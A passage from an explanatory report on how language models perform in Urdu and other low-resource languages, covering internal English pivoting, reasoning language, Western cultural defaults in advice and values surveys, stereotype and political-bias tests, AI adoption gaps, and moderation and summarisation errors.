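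The same study shows that the software used to read models' output can distort their scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored only 1.7% on the tasks with known answers, largely because it often wrote sentences such as "We will use Translate" instead of the exact format the software looked for. Showing it two worked examples of the format raised its score to 44%, while its accuracy on the answers the software could read hardly changed. Before the researchers corrected for this, the model also had the two highest agreement scores in the study, because two empty sequences count as identical. They left it out of the main results.

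A model can take the same steps in different languages and still be wrong. Across the models that followed the format, agreement between languages was only moderately linked to accuracy, and the link reversed in a quarter of the comparisons. On one common-sense test, Qwen3 scored 99% in its best language and 33% in its worst.

### The language of written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model reasons in English, a pupil in Karachi who reads only Urdu can't check the steps. Whether developers can change the language of the reasoning without making the answers worse depends on the language and the size of the model.

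Models may ignore instructions about which language to reason in, as they did in the agent study. A stronger method is for developers to start the reasoning with a phrase in the target language, and the model then continues in that language. A 2025 study by Qi and colleagues found that this makes models reason in the user's language much more often but lowers their accuracy.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used the method on three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models school maths problems from MGSM in eleven languages, cut off the reasoning at different points, and asked for an immediate answer. The score is accuracy averaged over all the cut-off points, so a model that reaches the answer early scores higher.

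| Model size (parameters) | English | Chinese | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 14 billion | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 32 billion | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Reasoning in Chinese worked about as well as reasoning in English, while reasoning in Swahili or Telugu worked much worse. The gap between English and Swahili narrowed only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.37, as the models grew. These scores can't separate the effect of reasoning in Swahili from the effect of misunderstanding the question.

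The models often reached the answer before they wrote it. In English, French and Chinese, the largest one solved roughly a fifth of the problems with no written reasoning. Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct answer through the layers and found that it emerged in a similar way in every language, along a path close to the English one. The similarity was greatest in languages with plenty of data and on problems the model solved. On competition problems, which are much harder, early answers were rare in every language, so the written steps matter more there.

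In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters questions in several languages, first with instructions in the same language and then with instructions in English. With English instructions, the share of replies in the language of the question fell from 45% to 8% on MMLU and from 66% to 7% on MGSM. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.5% on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, but fell from 66.6% to 57.0% on MGSM. The MGSM questions were only in English, French and Japanese, so there was less to gain from switching to English. The language of the instructions and the language of the reply also changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

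Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the model's last layers, which hold 3 to 5% of its parameters. The retrained model replied in the right language more than 98% of the time with no loss of accuracy, so the trade-off is avoidable, at least for the language of the final answer.

The evidence supports having a model reason in the user's language if it was trained on plenty of text in that language. If a model reasoned in a language like Swahili, it would currently give many fewer correct answers. Urdu, which was not in these tests, probably falls in between.

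### What English carries over, and what it can lose

The argument for the English pivot is that it gives speakers of languages with little text access to knowledge that a model learned in English. A model that processed each language separately could use only what it had learned from Urdu text to answer a physics question in Urdu. BLOOM, an older multilingual model that Tamo and colleagues also tested, showed no bias towards English in its middle layers, and it got fewer than 1% of the MGSM problems right. BLOOM is a weak model for other reasons, so this shows only that avoiding English is not enough to make a model good at other languages. Asking a model to translate a question into English first can also improve its answers.

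The case against models working in English internally is that English does not make every distinction that other languages do. A model that turns Urdu into English can lose the gender of the person who wrote "I teach", or which side of the family an uncle is on, and then has to guess when it translates back. Urdu also has three words for "you", depending on closeness and respect, where English has one.

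How serious this is depends on where the model pivots to English. In written reasoning, or an agent's translation step, the model produces actual English words, and any distinction they omit can be lost from the rest of the work. The model can still check the original message, so the loss is not certain, but it has to detect that a check is needed.

The risk of losing such distinctions is smaller inside the network, because the hidden state carries far more information than a single word. A state that the logit lens shows as "uncle" may also record that he is on the mother's side. Wendler and colleagues found that the lens doesn't capture most of the state, so the rest could hold such details. The kinship mistakes in the Urdu stories don't show whether either kind of loss caused them.

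A translation test could help show whether models work in English internally. Hindi and Urdu both have separate words for a mother's brother (*mama*) and a father's younger brother (*chacha*). Researchers could ask a model to translate Hindi sentences about a *mama* into Urdu, once directly and once after writing an English version. If the direct translations were right but those made through English often used *chacha*, the written English would be causing the errors. If both were often wrong, the model would be losing the distinction internally.

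## Western assumptions in what models say

A model that wrote every answer in English and then translated it perfectly into Urdu would be equally accurate on facts in both languages. It would pass any test of equal performance, but it would not necessarily be culturally neutral.

A factual answer, such as the boiling point of water, can be translated without loss, but advice is harder to translate. If a woman in Lahore writes that her parents have chosen a husband for her and she feels nothing for him, the model might reply that the decision is hers and that she should tell them so plainly. If a man in Multan with ageing parents asks whether to take a job in Dubai, the model might suggest that he hire a carer and stop feeling guilty. Many Pakistanis would tell the woman to have an aunt speak to her parents first, and the man to stay. A test of factual accuracy would not detect an error in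 either of the model's replies.

Questions about inheritance can involve both facts and values. Under the Islamic law that Pakistan applies to Muslims, a daughter normally inherits half as much as a son, and a model that got this wrong would lose marks on a factual test. But suppose a man asks whether to accept his sisters' offer to give up their shares of the family land, as sisters in Pakistan often do. Even a model that gets the law right has to choose whether to stress the sisters' financial security or the good relations with their brother that they may hope to keep.

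Translation doesn't cause any of this. A Pakistani who asked in English would get the same advice, and a model that composed everything in Urdu would give Texans advice based on Pakistani assumptions. Listing the options without recommending one doesn't fully help, because it still treats the marriage as the woman's decision alone. Advice of this kind always takes some view of who should decide. But the cultural-neutrality claim doesn't require perfect neutrality, only that a model does not carry one society's assumptions into every language.

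Researchers test models for Western assumptions by comparing their answers with opinion surveys, checking which names and foods they predict in a sentence, asking them questions that invite a stereotype, or asking them for advice.

### A map of values

The World Values Survey asks large samples of people in 120 countries and territories the same questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the questions to place countries on a map. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

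Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, a study they later extended to newer models, asked five GPT models the same ten questions in English. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", tried ten variations of that phrase, and placed the average answers on the map with 107 countries and territories. The distance between a model and a country is the ordinary straight-line distance:

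d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

All five models gave answers close to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and furthest from those of the African and Islamic countries. The models were then told to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. The table shows how this changed the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the real survey results.

| | No country named | Country named |
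|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Naming a country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to that country's for 71% of countries, with a large improvement for Jordan. But its default answers were already close to Finnish ones, and asking it to be Finnish moved them further away. A model's default answers and its knowledge of a country are therefore separate, and testing one gives little information about the other.

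*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on what models know about national values. It compares survey results from 40 countries with answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. When asked about a country, the models generally placed it close to its latest surveyed position, though their answers were several years out of date. They were worse at describing change. They captured only part of how far countries had moved since about 1999, showed movement where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals in a country's values.

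In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the original experiment on defaults with twelve models from American, European and Chinese developers, including one built for Arabic. Ten of them answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the GPT position that Tao and colleagues had reported, although most of the models were more than one unit away from it. Most of these models are now small or old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 1.28 on the self-expression axis, which is much lower than GPT-4o's 3.66 but still above the average country's score of about 0.4.

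### Beer after prayer

Surveys measure a model's stated opinions, which few users ask for. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) instead tested how models complete ordinary Arabic sentences. The researchers removed a word, such as a name, a dish or a drink, from each of 628 prompts taken from Twitter posts, and collected 20,368 Arab and Western items to fill the gaps. The title refers to one failure, in which a model suggested an alcoholic drink although the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer.

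For each prompt, they paired every Arab item with every Western one and counted how often the model gave the Western item a higher probability:

cultural bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the Western item wins) / (all pairs)

Suppose the gap calls for a drink, and the candidates are two Arab drinks, coffee and mint tea, and two Western ones, beer and whisky. Matching each Arab drink with each Western one makes four pairs. If the model prefers beer to mint tea but chooses the Arab drink in the other three pairs, its score is 25%. In prompts that clearly called for something Arab, a good model should score close to 0%. The 16 models tested scored between about 40% and 65%.

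The paper describes this as a preference for Western items, but a score of 50% means no preference. The scores were also about the same in neutral prompts, where any item would fit. So the models' main fault was ignoring the context, which is serious in a sentence about prayer but different from favouring Western items.

Even models trained only on Arabic text had high scores, which suggests that the Western assumptions came from the training text. To check, the researchers trained simple word-counting models on six Arabic collections. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western of the six. Developers usually treat it as high-quality text, but it has many articles on Western subjects. Local news and tweets were the least Western. These results support the suspicion that text in a language doesn't always reflect its speakers' assumptions.

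*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, extended the test to nine Asian languages, including Urdu. It tested four open models on items such as *nihari*, a Pakistani stew, and lasagne. In most cases the models ranked the Western item above the local one in 30% to 40% of pairs, even where only a local item made sense. Only 70 prompts of this kind were in Urdu. The results are better than chance and better than those for Arabic, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so the difference doesn't reliably measure progress.

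Other results in the study do not show a consistent Western bias. When picking out a name or dish from a paragraph in Urdu, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 were about 5 points more accurate with Western items, while Gemma 3 was 21 points more accurate with Pakistani ones. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, Llama and Gemma more often mislabelled those with Western items as negative.

### Asking for advice

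If a model translated perfectly but kept Western assumptions, they would show up in its advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten dilemmas. In one, the user feels no connection with the spouse their family has chosen. In another, the user is an eldest child with a job offer abroad and struggling parents. The prompts were in English or the main language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India".

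Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table shows average scores for some of the countries. The same prompts in English, with no country named, scored 4.23.

| | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
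| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

Most of the scores are well above 3, so the advice was individualist nearly everywhere, most strongly on marriage and women's careers. The exception is Hindi, where the models gave balanced advice without being told where the user lived. This result may not carry over to Urdu, which was not tested and whose speakers write for a different society.

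Jeripity Venkata's main finding is that the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, as measured by the World Values Survey. That figure is doubtful. On whether a wife should keep her career, the score for Indian opinion is 1.00, the bottom of the scale. According to the paper, this is because the country's average answer is at the floor of the survey scale, which would mean that every Indian respondent gave the most extreme answer. More likely, converting the survey answers stretched the scale so that the most extreme country landed at the end. Either way, a balanced reply with a score of 3 would count as two points too individualist for India.

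The scores in the table avoid this problem but have others. The scoring models had access to the user's country, which may have influenced their scores, and those scores correlated only moderately with each other (0.58). No one from the ten countries judged the advice.

### Stereotypes in English and Urdu

In stereotype tests, a model usually answers a question about a short scene with two people. For example, a teacher from Karachi and a farmer from rural Sindh are waiting in a bank, and the question is which of them could not read the form. The scene does not include this information, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the farmer is using a stereotype. A second version adds that the teacher had left his glasses at home, which makes the teacher the right answer.

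In *PakBBQ*, Hashmat, Mirza and Raza (2025) adapted an American test of this kind for Pakistan. They translated some items, replaced American groups and names in others, dropped those that made no sense in Pakistan, and wrote new ones about matters such as sect, region and the formality of someone's Urdu. Their 214 templates produce 17,180 questions in English and Urdu. In May 2025 they tested six models, telling each one that it was a Pakistani person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

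| | All questions, English | All questions, Urdu | New Pakistani questions, English | New Pakistani questions, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 80 | 72 | 68 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82 | 75 | 62 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 75 | 49 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 | 67 | 55 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 88 | 69 | 61 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 81 | 57 | 61 |

Every model did worse in Urdu. The paper's text gives the gap as 7 to 17 points, but its table shows gaps from 3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 19 for Flash-Lite.

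In the last two columns, the six models average 59% in both languages on the new Pakistani questions. On the items that the researchers translated directly from the American test, they average 89% in English and 75% in Urdu. Switching to English did not help with the questions about Pakistani society, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the language.

There are two reasons to be careful with that reading. The "English" versions of the questions on formality were in Roman Urdu, because English can't express the distinction, so the comparison is partly between two scripts. The new questions may also be less clear than the old ones. The researchers dropped a question only if the annotators disagreed about which group it stereotyped and also thought it had little relevance to Pakistan, so some doubtful questions probably stayed in.

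Hashmat and colleagues acknowledge that translation may also account for some of the overall gap. They used Google Translate for the Urdu version after two other systems made mistakes such as rendering "dark-skinned" with the word for "darkness".

Lower accuracy in Urdu did not mean more prejudice. The researchers calculated a separate bias score from the answers that named one of the two people:

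bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that named someone) − 1

A score of 1 means that the model always chose the answer that fits the stereotype, and −1 means that it never did. Most scores were negative, and more so in Urdu than in English. The Gemini models scored −1 in every category when the scene contained the answer. Taken at face value, this means they never picked the stereotyped answer, even when it was correct. If it was correct in half of those scenes, they would have got half of them wrong, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.0 Flash's 84% in English. The scores may therefore reflect how the researchers built the questions or counted the answers.

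### Political answers that change with the language

A language-independent model would express the same political views in every language. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested whether real models do this by giving 13 of them the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. The test is a popular online questionnaire that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Three native speakers of each language worked on the translations. The models wrote free-form answers, and a program sorted these into four grades from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

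The models' answers tended to be left-libertarian in English, but many models' answers became more authoritarian in the Pakistani languages. Claude's stayed libertarian. Answers in Pashto were the closest to those in English.

The economic direction of the shift is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. It places the GPT models on the authoritarian left in Pakistani languages, but elsewhere places answers in Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi on the authoritarian right. Another passage describes answers in Sindhi as consistently libertarian-left. It is safest to conclude only that the answers changed with the language.

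Part of the change may come from the measurement. The researchers give the example of an Urdu answer on the death penalty that the sorting program misclassified as support for violence because of its religious wording. If the program often made that mistake, models would look more authoritarian in Urdu even if their answers expressed the same positions. The test also comes from Western politics, and Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss traditions such as Islamic jurisprudence. They also took only one output per prompt.

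Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models have a single Western outlook and translate it into other languages. A model learns from Urdu text how Urdu speakers argue about blasphemy or the death penalty, and it may also use the language of a question to infer who is asking. Either would make its answers vary by language. An Urdu speaker who asks the same question in Urdu and English could get two different opinions from the same model without knowing that the language was the reason.

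Another small study, in English only, also found mixed results. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had a Gemini 3 model complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for each of five named countries and with no country named. For death, the answers with no country named were closer to the American answers than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For family, they were no closer to the American answers than to any others, and for success they were closer to the Japanese ones. Naming a country could also make the answers less varied. For India, 17 of 20 answers about death used the same image of a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside.

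### Objections to the measurements

A serious criticism of survey comparisons is that a model's answers depend on how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries, including Pakistan, had also answered. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

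Nguyen and Ahmad found the same with tone. Making the instructions friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the first experiment. Asked in thirty different ways whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its first one in 25 of the other 29 cases. They summed up the problem in a ratio for each model and question:

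noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences the researchers were trying to measure.

This is a good reason to ignore any ranking of models by culture. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the models lean the same way, because the ratio's denominator is the difference between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio would be high, however far the models were from Jordan. Changing the tone also tended to push the models further towards self-expression and secular values. We therefore know the general direction of their lean fairly well, but very little about their exact positions.

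Refusals are another difficulty. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would not answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality, nor would AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, answer the one on national pride. Countries differ most on these questions, so a model that avoids them can become impossible to place culturally.

Another objection is that a national average may describe nobody. If half of a country thinks divorce is never justifiable (1 on a ten-point scale) and the other half thinks it always is (10), the average is 5.5, and a model that answers "5" is close to the average but far from everyone's view. Pakistan has several large ethnic groups, each with its own language, as well as Sunni, Shia, Christian, Hindu and Ahmadi communities. A model could move closer to the Pakistani average and further from the views of a Baloch student or a Karachi Christian. That average also excludes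 Urdu speakers in India and Britain.

Even if developers could solve this and make a model give each country's majority view, the model would not be neutral either. If a husband wants his wife to leave her job and most people in their country agree with him, the model would tell her that he is right. The majority may also be hostile to the person asking. Naous and colleagues raise a milder version of this question in the Arabic study, noting that Arabic speakers outside the Arab world may prefer a model that fits the place where they live. A useful reply to the woman in Lahore would probably explain how her family is likely to see the matter and what she can do about it, without assuming that she agrees or disagrees with them.

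"Western" may be the wrong word for some models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did better than the three other models in the Camellia study at choosing Chinese, Japanese and Korean items. Yet three small versions of it fell in the self-expression half of Nguyen and Ahmad's map, like the American models. The map's questions were all in English, so the result doesn't show how Qwen answers in Chinese or Urdu. Developers in Pakistan who build on cheap Chinese models can't assume that findings about GPT apply to those models.

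### Does fluency hide an unchanged worldview?

Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, argued in 2026 that language models can express Western assumptions even when they answer in other languages. In an article republished by Asia Times, he describes a friend who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. ChatGPT replied in perfect Indonesian but advised the friend to put his own preferences first and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin calls it "epistemological persistence" when the language changes but the outlook stays the same.

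Barkin's own tests used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best example is the Indonesian word *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but which also covers an awareness of one's place among other people. The models mentioned this social meaning when asked to define the word, but when a question only used it, they treated *malu* as a private feeling to overcome by building confidence. The article describes typical replies without counting them, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

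The measurements support much of Barkin's argument. In Jeripity Venkata's test, advice in most languages was almost as individualist as advice in English when the user did not mention a country. But "unchanged" is too strong, because advice in Hindi was far more family-centred and political answers changed with the language. Barkin also explains the pattern by saying that models do their core reasoning in English and translate at the end, which is a stronger claim than the evidence from models' middle layers supports.

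The models had learned what *malu* means but did not use that knowledge until someone asked. Similarly, GPT-4o answered like a Jordanian only after being told to. These examples suggest that the models' Western assumptions are better described as a default than as a fixed worldview. A model often leaves the default when the prompt gives it a reason to, and sometimes overcorrects. This is more hopeful, because developers can change a default more easily than everything a model has learned. But it leaves users to supply the context, and someone asking in Urdu for help with a marriage proposal is unlikely to begin by explaining that families in Pakistan usually have a say.

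Barkin adds that fluency makes the problem harder to notice. People in northern Nigeria who watch Bollywood films know the films are foreign and can adjust for that, but a chatbot's perfect Indonesian gives users no sign that its assumptions are foreign. This is plausible, but none of the tests above measured it. Researchers could check by showing Pakistani readers unlabelled Urdu advice from a model and from Pakistani counsellors, then asking which they would follow and where they think each piece came from.

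## What the gap costs users in the Global South

People in the Global South are less likely to use AI than people in richer countries, possibly in part because it performs poorly in their languages. Those who do use it may get worse answers, or answers shaped by another society's assumptions. The evidence on these problems ranges from records of real conversations to tests without users.

### How many people use AI

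The most regular figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines the estimates in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter estimates that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告* ("Microsoft report", 2026). The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

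| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference (points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and in percentage points use is growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. Relative to each group's starting level, however, use grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South in the first quarter of 2026, and the ratio between their levels of use has barely changed in a year.

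Much of the gap comes from unequal internet access. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing use by access puts the rate of use among people online at about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which narrows the gap from 12 points to 7.

The effect is sharper in Pakistan. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the technical paper behind these estimates, puts AI use at 10% of working-age Pakistanis but 33% of those with internet access. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access, use among connected people averaged 23%, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. Language could still matter despite these similar rates, because where few people are online, those who are tend to be richer and better educated, and in Pakistan they are more likely to read English.

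All these figures are estimates. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for the devices people use, internet access and population. The result probably depends heavily on these adjustments in places where most people go online by phone.

### Does language predict use?

Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, sorted languages into three groups by how much web text they have, then assigned each of 147 countries and territories to the group of its dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose dominant language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% in the others.

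Most of those countries are also poor, so the researchers adjusted for income, electricity supply, internet access and the age of the population. They gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource group, since comparing Malawi with Norway would reveal little about language. After these adjustments, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.8. Use in these countries was about 10%, so without the language effect it would have been about 12%.

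The paper presents this as a shortfall of about 20%, which is correct relative to current use. The shortfall is less than a fifth of the raw gap of 11.4 points. Other factors in the model, such as income and internet access, account for most of the raw gap.

Even the smaller figure is uncertain. Four estimates of it range from 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two of the four confidence intervals just include zero. Few countries with better-resourced languages are as poor as those in the low-resource group, so after weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of only about 21 countries.

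The labels are also rough. French is the official language of both Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, but the study classes Benin as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource. Many people in Benin speak Fon or Yoruba at home, so counting the country as high-resource probably hides part of the effect. The estimate could also be too high, because the model leaves out literacy, digital skills and the quality of institutions, which the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists among the things that hold back adoption. If these are worse in countries with low-resource languages, they account for some of the 2.1 points.

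Language therefore probably reduces use, but by much less than poverty and lack of internet access do. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of language between 2024 and 2025.

Another kind of evidence would be a rise in use after models improve in a language, which Microsoft argues has happened in Asia. On a hard multiple-choice test, GPT-4o scored 69% in Japanese and 75% in English, while GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. The share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

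The timing fits, but GPT-5 was better in English too, and new image tools attracted users around the same time. Use also grew by more than 30% in Mongolia and Laos, whose languages are not in the multilingual test that Microsoft cites as evidence of improvement. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* had earlier named Laos as a country where a low-resource language held adoption back. Its growth may mean that models have improved in Lao, or that language mattered less than the report suggested.

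### The language people choose

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) provides data on the languages people type in, which user counts do not show. It covers 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Daepp and Slaughter sampled up to 250 users per country and included only people with at least five conversations.

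In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who mainly typed in English was generally higher than the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

The researchers then compared how often people used each language with how well 15 models scored in it on MMLU-ProX, a translated multiple-choice test. Languages with average scores below about 65%, even Arabic, were mostly used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. The languages of Europe and the Americas averaged 64.6%, those of Asia and Oceania 58.1%, and the five African languages 41.3%.

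The study does not follow people from one language to another, so it can't show that they tried their own language, got poor answers and switched to English. The early users of a new chatbot in Lagos or Karachi were probably better educated than their neighbours and more comfortable in English. Many were also doing schoolwork, which often has to be in English. In Pakistan, a student with an assignment in English would write to the chatbot in English even if its Urdu were flawless.

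The conversations are also more than two years old. The strongest models now score almost as well in Swahili as in English on one such test, so people may be making different choices today. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of improved models as a natural experiment. If people in Kenya switched to Swahili soon after a model got better at it, that would be much stronger evidence that poor quality had kept them from using it.

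### Medical questions

Wrong medical answers are the most obvious danger, though the evidence for Urdu comes only from tests. On the U-MIRAGE set of medical questions, models were 6% to 10% less accurate in Urdu than in English. At 10% lower accuracy, a model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly in English would answer 72 correctly in Urdu.

How much harm the gap does depends on what people ask and what they do with the answer. A mother in rural Sindh would describe her child's fever in her own words and might leave out the symptom that matters. A set of prepared questions does not test whether the model would ask about it. She might check the answer with a nurse, but if there is no nurse within a day's travel, the answer should be compared with the advice she would otherwise get, which could be worse than the chatbot's advice in Urdu.

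In most countries, fewer than 10% of Copilot users in 2024 used the chatbot mainly for household tasks or personal care, the category that includes health. But even people who rarely ask medical questions can be harmed by one bad answer.

### Summaries of Urdu newspapers

Historians and political scientists who study Pakistan have decades of Urdu newspapers to read, and AI summaries can help them get through the material faster. *Lost in Translation* (Khanum and Bashir, 2026), a paper for the world congress of library associations, examines how such summaries represent the original articles. It uses 120 articles published since 1947 on religion, regional politics and relations between civilians and the military, and three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.

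The paper describes four kinds of distortion:

- The summary leaves out politically or religiously important information.
- It loses meaning that the Urdu wording carries.
- It gets facts wrong.
- It reverses the article's judgement, so that criticism of a policy becomes support for it.

Loss of meaning is the hardest of these for a reader to detect. Urdu newspapers often use *shaheed* ("martyred") for a soldier who dies in battle and *halak* ("killed") for his opponent. An English summary reporting that both men were killed would be factually correct, but a researcher studying how the press viewed the conflict would lose the evidence. Translating *mamu* and *chacha* as "uncle" loses a distinction in the same way, but here the distinction is political.

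Khanum and Bashir report much more distortion in summaries of articles from before 1990. They blame errors in converting scanned pages to text and a lack of early Urdu journalism in the training data. The date makes sense, since Pakistani newspapers were mostly handwritten until the late 1980s. The two causes are hard to separate because both affect the same articles. Researchers could separate them by typing out some of the old articles and asking for new summaries. If the distortions disappeared, the conversion errors would be at fault.

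The paper's abstract gives no rates for the four distortions, and the researchers chose the articles deliberately instead of at random. Models also distort English articles when they summarise them, so the disadvantage of using Urdu is any extra distortion compared with English. The study is good evidence that these errors occur, but weak evidence of how often they occur or how much worse they are than in English.

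Someone who relies on the summary because they can't read Urdu can't check it against the newspaper, as a historian who reads Urdu could.

### Abusive posts that pass as normal

Online platforms increasingly use language models to find abusive posts. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) tested whether models judge the same post differently in Urdu and in English. They asked five models to label about 4,500 social media posts as hate, offensive or normal. Each model then translated every post into English, with instructions not to soften it, and labelled its own translation.

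The researchers counted how often the label changed. They also counted posts "missed in Urdu", which a model labelled normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English.

| | Missed in Urdu | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.9% | 31.6% |

The two small open models did worst, but a platform that checks millions of posts a day has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

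GPT-4o changed its label on 18% of posts, but only 2.4% were missed posts, labelled normal in Urdu and harmful in English. The rest moved between "hate" and "offensive", or were labelled harmful in Urdu and normal in English. Some of these changes could lead a platform to remove posts that it would have allowed in English, which would also harm Urdu speakers.

The paper attributes the changes to how the models apply safety rules in different scripts, not to any failure to understand Urdu. The experiment can't establish this, because a translation may be harsher or milder than the original, and a model may miss an insult because it doesn't know the slang. On a subset of 125 posts, the three larger models changed their labels on 12% to 15% of posts when the translations came from Google Translate, and on 19% to 25% when they came from a weaker open system, so translation quality affects the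 result. Models might also change some labels if the researchers reworded an English post, but the study did not measure that.

The figures probably also understate the problem because a post counts as missed only if the model flags the English version, which excludes abuse that the model fails to recognise in either language. In 1,216 cases, human annotators had labelled a post as hate and all five models passed the original as normal. The annotators may sometimes have been wrong, as with one post labelled "hate" that defended a religious minority.

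The averages also include two collections in Latin letters, one in Roman Urdu and one mixing Roman Urdu with English. Labels changed least often in these, so labels on posts in Urdu script must have changed more often than the table shows. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Roman Urdu shares more words and tokens with English. But each form of writing came from different datasets, and the mixed collection had labels for emotions instead of abuse, so the difference may not be due to the script.

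These tests used collections of posts that contain far more abuse than ordinary traffic, so 4.3% is not the share of all Urdu posts that would slip through on a live platform. Platforms also combine models with user reports and human moderators. Still, the study found that Perspective, Google's service for scoring abusive comments, covered 18 languages but not Urdu.

Safety training tends to cover low-resource languages less thoroughly, and Daepp and Slaughter warn that people who gain access to AI in those languages may therefore face more of its harms.

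### Writing with American suggestions

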